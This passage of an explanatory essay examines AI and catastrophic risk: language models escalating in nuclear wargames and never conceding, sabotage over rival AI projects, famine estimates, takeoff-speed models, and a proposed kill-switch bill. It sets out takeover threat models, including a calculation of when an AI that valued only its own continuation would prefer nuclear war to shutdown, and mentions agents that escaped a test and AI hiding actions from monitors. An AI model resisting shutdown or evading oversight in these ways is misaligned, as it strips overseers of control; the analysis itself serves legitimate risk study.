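The percentages are shares of each model's games, counting both sides when a model played itself. *Tactical* weapons are meant for military targets in a limited area, and *strategic* strikes are attacks on the enemy's homeland. The last column covers only three cases. Gemini chose all-out war once, and the simulated accidents turned two lesser nuclear choices by GPT-5.2 into all-out war.

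In 95% of Payne's games, both sides went at least as far as nuclear threats or alerts. Many games went further, but a model deliberately chose all-out war only once. AI Frontiers repeats the widely reported claim that the models "reached for the nuclear trigger 95% of the time", which makes it sound as though they launched an all-out attack in nearly every game.

No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest choice any of them made was to return to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9% of actions. Payne suggests that the models may have learned from training how to escalate but not how to give in, or that they may have treated any concession as ruinous to their reputation.

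GPT-5.2's behavior changed the most with circumstances. Without a deadline, it lost all four games against other models and reached the tactical level in only 17% of its games. With a deadline, it reached that level every time and won six of eight games. This is worrying because real nuclear decisions come with deadlines. But Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from the effects of other details in those scenarios.

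The accidents may be the most realistic part of the study. GPT-5.2 described one of its choices as "strictly limited to military targets", and the game then turned it into all-out war. A leader who stops just short of catastrophe leaves little room for mistakes. If each turn at that level carried a 5% chance of a disastrous accident, the chance of at least one in ten turns would be

$$1-0.95^{10}\approx 40\%.$$

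Wargames like these are weak evidence of what an AI would do with real weapons. Payne ran only 21 games and gave one of the two countries a risk-taking leader, so some of the aggression came from that role. The models may also have treated the crisis as a game, since nobody would die. All three are much less capable than the models of December 2026, and later training may have made newer ones more cautious or better at winning.

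Payne reports that Lamparth and colleagues (2024) gave language models and national security experts the same crisis between the United States and China. The models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and their choices depended heavily on how the researchers described the situation. These results don't show that the models wanted war, but they are a good reason not to let such a model advise a president alone, since an adviser who never suggests a concession leaves out some of the best ways to end a crisis.

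### Fighting over AI itself

A nuclear war could also begin because one state feared another's AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that a state close to building superintelligence would threaten its rivals, because it could use the system to dominate them or lose control of it, which might endanger everyone. They expect rivals to respond with sabotage, from secret interference to physical attacks on data centres. They call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the idea that two nuclear powers won't attack each other because neither would survive.

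They see this as a way to keep the peace. If every government knows that rushing to build superintelligence will provoke sabotage, none has much to gain from trying. They recommend that states make the limits clear and build large data centres away from cities, so that an attack on one would kill fewer people.

The analogy with nuclear deterrence is imperfect. A nuclear attack is unmistakable, but nobody can say exactly when a research project becomes a bid for superintelligence. A government might strike too early because of a rumour, or wait too long. The state under attack might not know whether its enemy meant to destroy a data centre or to start a war.

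Suppose that a leader thinks a rival's project has a probability $p$ of succeeding and inflicting a loss $L$. An attack on the project would stop it, but has a probability $n$ of leading to a nuclear war with a loss $N$. Ignoring other costs, the leader expects to lose less by attacking if

$$pL>nN.$$

A leader who thinks permanent domination is as bad as nuclear war sets $L$ equal to $N$, and attacks whenever $p$ is greater than $n$. If the project has a 30% chance of succeeding and the chance of nuclear war is 10%, this leader attacks, but a leader who thinks domination is only a quarter as bad as nuclear war does not. So the danger depends on what leaders believe about superintelligence, and would exist even if nobody could build it.

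AI Frontiers explains why those beliefs may be unusually extreme. Countries have often tolerated being behind in an arms race. Between 1908 and 1912 Germany launched 17 large warships to Britain's 29 and still felt able to fight, and China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads against 3,700. But leaders may think that second place in AI is worthless and that they could never catch up. RAND's *How Might Artificial Intelligence Affect the Risk of Nuclear War?* (2018) similarly argues that a nearly effective military capability "might be even more dangerous than one that already works". A rival may feel that it has to act before the technology is ready.

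A frightened rival seems at least as likely to start a nuclear war as a deceptive AI, because that would require only fear and bad judgement, which have started wars before. The two dangers also need different remedies. Perfect alignment would remove the danger from misaligned AI, but it could make a rival more afraid of an AI that did exactly what its owner wanted.

### How many people would die

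Vermeer argues in Scientific American that even if an AI could launch every warhead, some people would probably survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all usable farmland. Smoke from fires could reach the upper atmosphere and block sunlight, causing a *nuclear winter*, but even attacks on the places with the most to burn would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. He thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species.

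Hunger would kill many more people than the explosions. In 2022, Lili Xia and colleagues used climate, crop and fishery models to estimate how much food the world could produce after nuclear wars of different sizes. They found that a war between India and Pakistan could cause more than 2 billion deaths, and one between the United States and Russia more than 5 billion. In the largest war they modelled, which put 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere, calories from the world's main crops fell by about 90% within a few years.

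These estimates depend on how much soot would rise high enough to stay aloft for years. In 2018, researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory simulated a regional war and found far less soot at that height than earlier work had assumed, and little effect on the climate. Xia and colleagues also assumed that countries would stop trading food, which would make famine much worse, but they did not count deaths from the collapse of medicine, transport and government, which would add to the total.

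RAND's conclusion and the famine estimates are compatible, because five billion deaths would still leave more than a billion people alive, with the best chances in places such as Australia and New Zealand. RAND is therefore probably right that some people would survive, but most people can learn very little from that about their own chances. Vermeer and his colleagues also warned that the survivors would be far more vulnerable to the next catastrophe, so the risk of eventual extinction could be high even with a viable population.

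### What an AI would gain or lose

The Existential Risk Observatory objects that RAND's team looked for a single blow that would kill everyone, whereas conquerors rarely kill all their subjects. It gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after the German bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 of its 9 million people, little more than 0.01%. It argues that an AI that had taken control in a similar way could cause extinction later by any means "and over any timespan". A commenter defending the post adds that such an AI would be in no hurry, because it would have billions of years.

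The objection is a good one against anyone who takes RAND's conclusion as a reason not to worry about takeover. But Germany had an army in the Netherlands to enforce its orders after the surrender, and an AI would need some way of enforcing its own. The Dutch surrendered because they expected most people to survive the occupation, and they had allies, who ended it five years later. People would have much less reason to surrender to an AI if they thought it intended to kill them anyway.

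An AI that could get its way by threatening to use nuclear weapons would usually have little reason to fire them. Most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China, which would be obvious targets in a large war. Explosions would destroy data centres and power lines, and soot would reduce the output of solar panels. The war would also kill people the AI might still need to maintain its hardware.

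It might still prefer war to being switched off. Let $d$ be the chance that people will shut it down if it does nothing, and $s$ the chance that it will keep running after a nuclear war. If it cares only about continuing to run, it prefers war when

$$s>1-d.$$

An AI that depended on human labour might have a 1% chance of surviving a nuclear war, so it would choose war only if it was more than 99% sure that people would otherwise shut it down. An AI with its own robots and power stations far from any target might have a 60% chance, and would choose war if it thought shutdown was more than 40% likely. In practice both thresholds would be higher, because a ruined world would usually be less useful for the AI's goals.

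Starting a nuclear war therefore makes little sense as the first step of a careful AI's plan. An AI would more plausibly start one by mistake, because it expected to lose everything, or in pursuit of a goal that doesn't require it to survive. Humans could also start a nuclear war over AI without any of these conditions being met.

### What governments have promised

After President Biden and President Xi met in Lima in November 2024, the White House said that they had "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to Reuters' *Biden, Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons* (2024). The published statement isn't a treaty and has no means of verification. The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024) reports that Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, said neither country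 had been about to hand over control and called the principle "a good place to start".

The understanding that President Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen two years later is broader and less definite. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) gives US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's account of it. He said that humans should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. He didn't mention nuclear weapons specifically. None of the written statements released after the talks mentioned the agreement, Voice of America reported in November 2026 in "US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI...". According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither government has explained how the agreement will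 work.

"Involved" is also a weaker word than "control", since a person who presses a button because an AI tells them to is still involved in the decision. Britain, France and the United States made a more demanding written commitment in 2022, which covers the actions that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out. It would apply to an AI that interpreted satellite warnings for a president. Section 1638 of the US defence authorisation act for 2025, which a later Congress could change, also calls for a human in the loop, according to AI Frontiers.

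The two governments put more practical measures in writing in September 2026. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two armed forces also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. These measures don't restrict what either country may automate, but if an AI deceived one side, or a warning system failed as one did in 1979, officials could use these channels to ask the other side what was happening before deciding how to respond.

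## How quickly it could happen

Most of the safeguards described so far work only if people have time to use them. Repair crews have to reach a substation, officials have to call their counterparts, and voters have to notice they are losing influence. People who expect a superintelligence to win often say there would be no time for any of this.

The scenario has three stages, and each could move at a different speed. *Takeoff*, the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence, could last days or decades. The superintelligence would then need time to gain power that people could not take back. Any harm to people could follow quickly or slowly. An AI could become superintelligent within months but need ten years to gain control, or it could take power in a week and let people live out their lives. A weaker AI could trick a government into a nuclear war without any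 takeoff.

### How long takeoff could last

I. J. Good argued that a machine better than people at designing machines would design a still better one. This is a reason to expect progress to speed up, but not a way to estimate by how much, and each improvement might be harder to find than the last. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described the rate of improvement as the effort put into making a system smarter divided by the difficulty of doing so. An AI that works on itself adds to the effort, and progress speeds up if the effort grows faster than the difficulty.

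Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it lasted minutes, hours or days, moderate if it lasted months or years, and slow if it lasted decades or centuries. People could do almost nothing during a fast takeoff, while a slow one would give them time to create and test new institutions. Other writers use "slow" for something much quicker. Paul Christiano suggested in 2018 that a takeoff is slow if the world economy doubles over four years before it first doubles in a single year. The economy usually grows about 3% a year and takes more than twenty years to double, so even Christiano's slow takeoff would be far faster than anything in economic history.

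### AI that improves its own software

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson analysed the quickest plausible kind of takeoff in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In this scenario, AIs do all the research on AI software while the number of chips stays the same. Nobody has to build a factory or a power station first, so progress could in principle be as fast as the AIs' research.

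What matters in this model is software *efficiency*, the amount of useful AI work that a given set of chips can do. If efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Let $r$ be the number of times efficiency doubles each time the total amount of research ever done doubles. Writing $E$ for efficiency and $R$ for total research,

$$E\propto R^{\,r}.$$

To double $E$, the AIs have to multiply $R$ by $2^{1/r}$. Each doubling of efficiency therefore takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much new research as the one before. But there are now twice as many AIs to do it, so the time it takes changes by a factor of

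$$\frac{2^{1/r}}{2}=2^{\,1/r-1}.$$

If $r$ is greater than 1, this factor is less than 1 and each doubling comes sooner than the last. If $r$ is less than 1, progress slows down even though more and more AIs are working on it. The results are very different if the first doubling takes six months:

| $r$ | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | about 20 months |
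| 1.2 | 0.89 | about 38 months |
| 1 | 1 | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | about 12 years |
| 0.5 | 2 | about 510 years |

At $r=2$, the tenth doubling takes only about eight days. If the formula held forever, there would be infinitely many doublings within 21 months, which is impossible because there must be some limit to how much a chip can do. So $r$ would have to fall eventually, but nobody knows how much software could improve before then.

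Ten doublings make software about a thousand times as efficient, which may or may not be enough to turn a human-level researcher into a superintelligence. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* offers a rough comparison with the progress from GPT-2, whose writing was barely coherent, to GPT-4, which came out about four years later. Effective computing power (the amount that older methods would have needed to get the same results) probably grew about ten-million-fold in that time. Measured in doublings, a thousandfold gain is a little over two-fifths of that growth. That would be a very large improvement, but GPT-2 and GPT-4 were both below human level, and a similar gain above it might have larger or smaller effects.

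### Estimates of r, and the need for experiments

Eth and Davidson concluded from past research that the feedback could plausibly overcome the growing difficulty of finding improvements. In a follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Tom Houlden used a central estimate of about 1.2 for the initial value of $r$, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6. They thought full automation of AI research had about a 60% chance of compressing more than three years of progress into one year, and about a 20% chance of compressing more than ten.

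That range covers nearly everything in the table. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and language models, and they too fall on both sides of 1. Calculating $r$ requires knowing how much research was done and how much efficiency it gained, and the available measures of both are very imperfect. For example, a count of a company's researchers leaves out the computing power they used. The data therefore neither rule out a software explosion nor establish that one is likely.

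Computing power may be the most important obstacle. Researchers spend much of it on experiments, and a million brilliant AIs might be stuck waiting for the same chips. The model can include this with one more number, $\alpha$, which measures how much extra research the AIs do when their numbers grow but their chips don't. If doubling the AIs multiplies research by $2^{\alpha}$ rather than 2, each doubling of efficiency takes

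$$2^{\,1/r-\alpha}$$

times as long as the last, and progress speeds up only if $r$ exceeds $1/\alpha$. With $\alpha=0.5$, a hundred times as many AIs would do only ten times as much research. At $r=1.2$, ten doublings would then take about 17 years instead of three.

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used data from four AI companies in 2025 to try to measure whether research labour can substitute for computing power. In one version of their analysis, more labour could largely make up for scarce computing power, but it could not in a version that allowed for the growing size of experiments on the most advanced models. More efficient software should let each experiment use less computing power, and good researchers waste fewer experiments, so the same number of chips could produce more useful results. But if some experiments have to be large and take months, more thinking will not shorten them.

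### How fast AI is improving now

METR measures progress by a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported that time horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, are doubling about every 3.6 months. That is a tenfold increase each year. The best public models could handle tasks of about an hour in March 2025 and up to 27 hours by November 2026. If the trend continued, they would reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work, in

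$$3.6\times\log_2\frac{2{,}000}{27}\approx 22\text{ months}.$$

METR's time horizons grew closer to threefold a year before 2024, according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, which discusses an earlier METR update. It predicted that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning became a large share of spending on computing power. This is sensible because a company can raise that share from almost nothing to half only once. METR's November figure is still about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

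The time horizon and the efficiency in Eth and Davidson's model measure different things, though people sometimes treat a doubling of one as a doubling of the other. The time horizon has risen while companies bought more chips and hired more researchers. It also describes a particular kind of work. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that the tasks behind its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, so METR has had to develop longer ones to keep up with the models. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found faster progress on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answers. It found no similar acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that models take without outside tools, but it had little older data for comparison.

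In AI research, a computer can check whether new software trains a model faster, but it can't easily check whether an unusual idea deserves six months of experiments. If such judgements limit progress, time horizons could keep doubling for a while without a takeoff.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that better algorithms have accounted for most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with less computing power than outsiders had assumed. This makes a software takeoff more plausible, because large gains evidently don't always require much larger training runs. Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that algorithms became about six times as efficient each year, which means their efficiency doubled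 in under five months. The six months in the table is therefore a reasonable starting point.

But Kaplan also called computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. The algorithms improved while researchers had a growing supply of chips for experiments, so they might improve more slowly if that supply stopped growing. His two statements are consistent if companies need relatively little computing power to train a good model but a great deal to discover how to train one.

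### The record of forecasts

Forecasters have mostly expected AI to improve more slowly than it did. Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of predictions with events in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Members of the public and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) were furthest off. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd had expected models to score 32% on FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics test, by the end of 2026, and they reached 94% by September. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in yearly revenue by the end of the year, and by Todd's count the companies had reached $100 billion by July.

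This is a good reason not to trust a forecast merely because it sounds moderate. It is a weaker reason to believe forecasts of a sudden takeover, because eighteen months is a short record and most of the surprises concerned tests and sales. A forecaster can be right that AI will soon solve hard mathematics problems but wrong about how quickly it could build a power station.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think changes in people and organisations will determine how quickly AI affects the world. Factories, for example, had electric motors for decades before they gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign buildings and retrain workers. Similarly, a hospital that buys an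 excellent AI system still has to decide who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

This argument is persuasive for AI that people adopt voluntarily. Slow adoption would also delay a misaligned AI that was waiting for utilities and armies to hand over control, but it gives less protection against one that doesn't ask permission. The Hugging Face agents, for example, did not wait for that company's approval. Even so, an AI that could act without approval would still have to get steel, concrete and electricity.

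### Sudden and gradual takeover

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* describes a range of ways people might lose control. At one extreme, a single AI cooperates for a time and then suddenly seizes power. At the other, people lose control gradually, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

A sudden takeover is easier to imagine if one AI is far ahead of all the others. The same paper reports a common belief that once AI does the research, any lead over competitors will keep growing. In Eth and Davidson's model, whether this happens depends on $r$. If two projects follow the same path three months apart and $r=1$, the leader's software is always about 1.4 times as efficient as its rival's. If $r=2$, it is about 32 times as efficient by the time the leader's efficiency has doubled ten times. A fast takeoff therefore gives people less time and makes it less likely that other AIs could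 help stop the leading one. The comparison assumes that nobody closes the gap overnight by stealing or copying the leader's software.

*AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues (2025), is probably the best-known account of a fast takeoff. In it, a fictional American company automates its own research, and its systems go from skilled programmer to superintelligence within about a year. The story has two endings. In one, the company and the government keep giving a misaligned AI more authority because they fear losing to China, and the AI kills almost everyone in 2030, once it has a robot economy and doesn't need people. In the other, the developers slow down and replace the system with one they can understand better, and a small group of people stays in control.

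In *AI 2027*, the takeoff, the takeover and the killing happen at quite different speeds, although the scenario is often cited as an example of how suddenly people could lose. The takeoff lasts months. The takeover is gradual, because people hand over most of the power themselves. The killing comes more than two years after the AI becomes superintelligent. People have plenty of time to act, but they don't use it because the AI seems helpful and their rivals seem dangerous. Like any single story, *AI 2027* can show that its events are consistent with one another, but not that they are probable.

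### The analogy with Pizarro

Those who think a takeover could be sudden often compare it to the Spanish conquest of the Americas. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes Hendrycks and his co-authors, who compare a country that had the only superintelligence to the conquistadors who overwhelmed the Aztecs. In a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, Kokotajlo used several such conquests to argue that a small group with modest advantages can defeat a much larger society.

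In November 1532 Francisco Pizarro and 168 men captured the Inca emperor, Atahualpa, in a single afternoon. The empire had perhaps ten million people, and thousands of Atahualpa's soldiers were camped nearby. Pizarro's men had steel, horses and guns. They also knew how Cortés had captured the Aztec ruler a decade earlier, while the Incas had no comparable knowledge of the Spaniards.

The analogy establishes that numbers alone don't protect a society, but it has several faults as evidence about AI. A disease from Europe had probably already killed the previous emperor, and two of his sons had just fought a civil war over the succession. Thousands of local people who resented Inca rule then fought on the Spanish side. Without the epidemic, the war and the allies, 168 men would probably not have conquered the empire.

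The conquest also took much longer than the afternoon in which Pizarro captured the emperor. He needed another year to reach the capital, Cuzco, and an Inca army besieged the city for months in 1536. It took the Spaniards forty years to gain power that the Incas could not take back, and the last independent Inca state did not fall until 1572. The Spaniards didn't want to wipe out the Incas either, since they needed people to work in the mines, much as an AI today would still need human labour.

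Conquests like Pizarro's are also a biased sample, because people remember the expeditions that succeeded. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with about 300 men, of whom four survived. Hernando de Soto, one of Pizarro's captains at the capture of Atahualpa, later led about 600 men through what is now the southeastern United States. They had the same weapons and more experience, but they found no single ruler whose capture would give them an empire, and about half of them died, including de Soto. A society may be easier to take over if it depends on a few central points, and people deciding how to run their power grids can learn more from that than from the number of Pizarro's soldiers.

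### How fast robot industry could grow

An AI that wanted to do without people would need a very large number of machines. Cotra guessed that keeping AI running now takes tens of millions of people, while manufacturers have made humanoid robots only in the thousands or tens of thousands. Starting with 10,000 robots, an AI would need about eleven doublings to reach 20 million. If each doubling takes a time $D$, the total is

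$$D\times\log_2\frac{20{,}000{,}000}{10{,}000}\approx 11D.$$

At the present growth rate of factory robots, about eight years per doubling, this would take nearly ninety years. It would take eleven years if the number doubled every year, and less than three if it doubled every three months. These figures assume that each robot could replace a worker, which today's robots can't do.

In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Davidson and Rose Hadshar suggest that fully automated factories might at first double their output in about a year, and then double it faster as the technology improved. Yearly doubling has a partial precedent. American factories produced about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and 96,000 in 1944, or four doublings in four years. They converted existing plants, hired millions of workers and had the government's full support.

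Kokotajlo expects a robot economy within months, which would be much harder to achieve. To get from 10,000 robots to 20 million in six months, an AI would have to double the number about every 17 days. It could start with many more robots by taking over car factories, but the suppliers would also have to keep pace. Robots contain motors, chips and batteries, and making these requires mines and power stations. If a new mine takes two years to open, a factory that can build a robot in an hour will soon run out of metal. A superintelligence might find substitutes or design machines that need fewer kinds of parts, but it would still have to test its designs, and some tests take a fixed amount of time.

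The slowness of construction seems the best reason to doubt that all three speeds could be very fast at once. Software can copy itself in minutes, but concrete takes about a month to reach its design strength. An AI might go from human level to superintelligence before people noticed and still need years of construction before it could survive without them.

### How quickly harm would follow

The speed of harm depends mostly on how the AI causes it. Nuclear missiles can reach their targets within half an hour, though most of the deaths in a large war would come from famine over the following years. A long power failure kills people over weeks and months. If growing industry used up farmland or overheated the planet, the harm could build up over decades. Greenblatt's estimates of extinction cover up to 300 years after the takeover.

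The quickest kinds of harm, such as nuclear war, are often the least useful to an AI that still needs people, so a careful AI would have a reason to wait. Sudden harm could therefore come earlier, from a less capable system that was careless or desperate. An AI that tried to seize power and failed could also cause harm before any takeover.

A delay between takeover and harm would help people only if they could still use the time. In Peru, forty years of resistance to the Spanish conquest did not restore the Inca empire. Time is most useful before the takeover, when governments and companies can still switch a system off or refuse to hand over control.

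### Whether people could react in time

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* asks what would have happened if the last hundred years of technology had arrived in ten. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had about 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, wrote that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, they would have taken a different and much riskier course. If technology developed ten times faster and people stayed the same, the effect would be like keeping the old pace of technology but having everyone awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

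Institutions can also be slow to act. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the American drug regulator held a crucial meeting on Pfizer's vaccine almost a month after the company announced its trial results, perhaps partly because the law required 15 days' notice of such meetings. AI advisers could help people understand events sooner, but they can't shorten a notice period, and they might be copies of the system people are worried about.

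People could start responding only after the first convincing sign of danger, which may come long after takeoff begins. An AI that hides its goals could give no warning during a twenty-year takeoff, while a clumsy escape attempt could give people plenty of warning even if progress was fast. The incidents of summer 2026 were warning signs of this kind. OpenAI was slow to notice its agents' attack, but AISI promptly shut down its own tests, which suggests that people can act quickly when they are watching and have the authority to turn a system off.

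Two members of the US House of Representatives, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, want the government to have that authority too. They introduced a bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, although the draft is dated 13 July. Their bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), would require companies to keep the technical ability to stop a powerful AI system, cut off its users or shut it down. Companies would have to report a serious incident to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days of learning about it. The department could then order the company to slow down or stop the system, and the company would have to obey during any appeal.

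The department could act only after it determined that an incident "has occurred", but the definition of an incident is broad. It includes conduct that the developer did not intend and that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage. It also includes an AI resisting a lawful shutdown, hiding an action from a monitoring system or pursuing a goal that its developer did not intend. Officials could therefore step in before anyone was hurt, but only if somebody noticed such behavior.

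The limits on which systems count are a more serious weakness. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill covers systems that companies offer to outsiders, and excludes incidents during structured testing. The Hugging Face attack began in a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. A lawyer could argue that it stopped being a test once the agents escaped, because the bill defines red-teaming, a kind of adversarial testing, as taking place in a controlled environment. But the bill still wouldn't cover the unreleased model. The system must also have earned the company at least $500 million in the previous year, which a new model can't have done. A software takeoff would probably happen inside a company, among models that nobody outside could buy. The department would have to review the definitions within 90 days of the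 bill becoming law and every year after that, so it could close these gaps.

The 15 days could also be too long. If $r$ were 2, software efficiency could double about twice in that time near the end of the ten doublings. The maximum fine for ignoring an emergency order is $20 million a day, about 7% of the combined daily revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by Todd's figures for July. A company that thought it was about to build a superintelligence might pay the fine rather than comply, although the government could also ask a court to intervene.

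By late November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, Broadband Breakfast reports. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the session ends in early January. If that fails, he would have to introduce it again, though by then he will be part of the House leadership. Klare describes strong opposition from the White House and investors to any limits on advanced AI. At METR's rate, AI time horizons would have more than doubled in the four months from the bill's introduction to late November.

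Whatever the law said, an off switch would be useless once an AI had copied itself to computers that its developer didn't control. In a gradual takeover, the AI might already be running hospitals and power grids by the time people wanted to turn it off. The bill tells the department to consider the risk that a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, and whether to require companies to be able to move essential work to a backup system or an earlier version of the AI. Without such a backup, an official with the legal power to turn off an AI might be unwilling to cause a blackout.
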